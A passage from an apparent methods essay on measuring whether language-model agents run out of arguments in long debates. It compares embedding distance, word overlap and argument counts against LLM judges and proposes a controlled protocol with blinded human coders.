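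Each judge rated overall similarity of meaning from 1 to 5 and was told not to rely on shared wording. It separately rated overlap in main topic from 1 to 3. The table shows rank correlations between these ratings and cosine distance. A perfect match would be −1, because similarity should fall as distance rises.

| Judge | Similarity of meaning | Overlap in topic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.861 | −0.751 |
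| Claude Opus 5 | −0.717 | −0.731 |
| Average of both ratings | −0.856 | −0.765 |

These correlations are strong, and the judges were consistent. They gave the same rating of meaning in 68% of cases, and their ratings changed little when they rated 20 pairs again in reverse order. This suggests that large distances between windows usually reflect a difference in content that a careful reader would notice.

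But both judges are language models, and no human rated the pairs, so the judges may share habits with each other and with the embedding model. Distance predicted GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings of meaning better than Claude Opus 5's ratings did (the two judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.782). This may be because OpenAI makes both GPT-5.6 Sol and the embedding model, and the two share habits, or because Claude Opus 5's ratings were noisier.

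The sample also pooled all five models. Only about 20% of the possible pairs come from the same model, and 6.6% from the same run. At those rates, about 13 of the 200 pairs would compare two windows of one run, as displacement does. The other pairs are easier, because different models settled on different subjects and a classifier could recognise the models from their embeddings.

A correlation usually weakens when the texts become more alike. If distances within one topic varied only 30% as much as distances across the whole sample, a correlation of −0.856 would weaken to about −0.44, assuming a straight-line relationship with constant scatter.

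Distance correlated almost as strongly with topic overlap as with similarity of meaning. The embeddings may still have detected more than topic, since holding the averaged topic ratings constant would leave a correlation of at least 0.6 in absolute value between distance and judged meaning, however strongly the two ratings correlate with each other. But a three-point scale records topics only roughly, so the five-point ratings of meaning may also reflect finer differences in topic. The check therefore can't show that distance tracks arguments within one topic, and these conversations had no set question to argue about.

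The closest evidence on that point comes from the debates studied by Lai, where human labels of repetition matched embedding similarity only weakly. Lai describes the similarity score as an aggregate diagnostic, not a direct human judgment of repetition.

### What each measure can detect

Since no measure passes every test, some studies use several. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports embedding distance, word overlap, the Vendi Score and a measure of entailment. The table shows how the main kinds of measures can help in studying a debate.

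| Measure | What it detects | What fools it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Repeated wording | Paraphrase, denial, length | Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o on 67% to 74% of readable pairs and 28% to 40% of others (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala) |
| Distinct words or sequences | Varied wording | Length, new nouns, nonsense | 67% to 77% accuracy in the content test (Tevet and Berant) |
| Embedding spread | Varied subject matter | Denial, small changes of fact, changes of subject | 79% to 90% in the content test; weak match for arguments in a debate (Lai) |
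| Displacement | Distance from the opening subject | Changes of subject, averaging over long windows | Correlation of −0.86 with judged similarity in pooled windows (Kong and colleagues) |
| Style embeddings | Varied tone and form | New arguments in the same style | Miss diversity of meaning (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*) |
| Entailment | Implication and contradiction | A more specific version of the same argument | – |
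| Stance entropy | Agreement on a stated position | Politeness, wording of the statement, new reasons for the same side | Annotators matched the intended stance in 98% of cases (Wan and colleagues) |
| Count of arguments | Reasons raised, repeated and dropped | Unclear rules for merging | Kappa of 0.37 to 0.50 for matching arguments to key points |

Clearer rules and more coders can reduce the disagreement that weakens a count of arguments. More data would not fix the problems with the other measures. For example, a word count would still treat a paraphrase as different words, without registering that the meaning is the same.

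### A protocol for a long debate

Suppose researchers want to know whether two agents run out of arguments when they discuss closing a city centre to cars. Before the first run, they should write down the exact question, a reference list of arguments and the measures they will report. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) fixes its set of measures in advance on the grounds that no single metric captures diversity. Fixing the measures early also prevents researchers from choosing whichever one shows the largest decline.

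Ten runs of 40,000 tokens each would be reasonable. In Kong and colleagues' test, going from three runs to six halved the uncertainty about diversity between runs. Every run should have the same question and instructions but a different opening message. Researchers also need ten runs in which a single agent writes 40,000 tokens on the same question. These should be matched by tokens rather than rounds because groups write more per round.

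They then cut every run into 20 windows of 2,000 tokens, which removes most of the effect of length. For measures that depend on the number of texts, they divide each window into pieces of equal size. Four comparisons separate the possible causes of a change:

| Comparison | How to make it | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Real order and shuffled order | Shuffle the turns of a run 1,000 times and cut new windows each time | The change depends on time |
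| Real partners and artificial pairs | Combine agent A from one run with agent B from another at the same turns, which gives 90 pairs | Partners adapted to each other |
| Two agents and a single agent | Compare windows at the same token count | Conversation added to the narrowing or reduced it |
| Early and late windows across runs | Compare all ten runs at the same point | Separate groups became more alike or less alike |

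The measures also need a test on the debate's own text. The researchers can take 50 windows and make edited copies of each: one reworded, one with an argument removed, one with an argument added in the same style, one with a claim negated, one with padding, and one with a passage on another subject. A person should check that each edit made only the intended change. The sensitivity score then shows which measures respond to arguments on this question. The copies also show how large a change has to be before a measure detects it.

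For the hand-coded sample, two people list the arguments in the first, tenth and last window of each of the ten conversations between agents. These 30 windows contain about 45,000 words, which take each coder roughly four hours to read, plus the time for coding. The coders should receive the windows in random order, without turn numbers, so that they can't tell which windows are late and expect those to be repetitive. They do need some of the surrounding text to tell what words refer to. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) points out that "ruler" in one statement and "king" in another may refer to the same person if both statements concern a monarchy.

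To decide whether two arguments match, the coders could use the four levels with which Kim and colleagues had a model compare supporting arguments:

- Equivalent, such as sentences 1 and 2.
- Strong overlap, such as sentence 1 and the claim that closure will cut pollution near schools.
- Weak overlap, such as sentence 1 and the claim that closure will reduce noise, which is also about the environment but gives a different reason.
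- Different, such as sentences 1 and 4.

No label on this scale fits sentence 3, so the coders need a fifth label for denials. They would also benefit from a label for remarks on another subject, like the "different topics" category in the argument-similarity task that *ArgBench* (2026) describes. Reporting the count twice, first merging only equivalent arguments and then also merging those with strong overlap, would show how much the result depends on the merging rule.

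An argument in the last window may look new only because nobody coded the window in which it first appeared. To check, a program can use embeddings to find the five most similar passages from earlier in the run, much as Lai's score uses the single closest argument, and a coder can then decide whether any of them makes the same point. The search could still miss a reworded argument, so the coders should also read a few complete runs.

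If the coders agree well enough, a language model could code the remaining windows. It should compare each pair of arguments in both orders. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala simply asked their judge which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second set 87% of the time, even though they had randomised the order. The model should also agree with each coder about as well as the coders agree with each other. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 89.9% of ratings, compared with 91.6% between people. But that study compared the judge with the combined human ratings, which are less noisy than one person's, and this raises the judge's figure.

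Finally, the researchers can correlate each automatic measure with the number of different arguments in the 30 coded windows. All of these windows concern the same question, so this tests whether a measure tracks the arguments within a single question, which the blinded check of pooled conversations could not do. With only 30 windows, the estimate is rough. A correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73, or wider if windows from the same run resemble each other. A measure whose interval includes zero should not replace the argument count in the uncoded windows.
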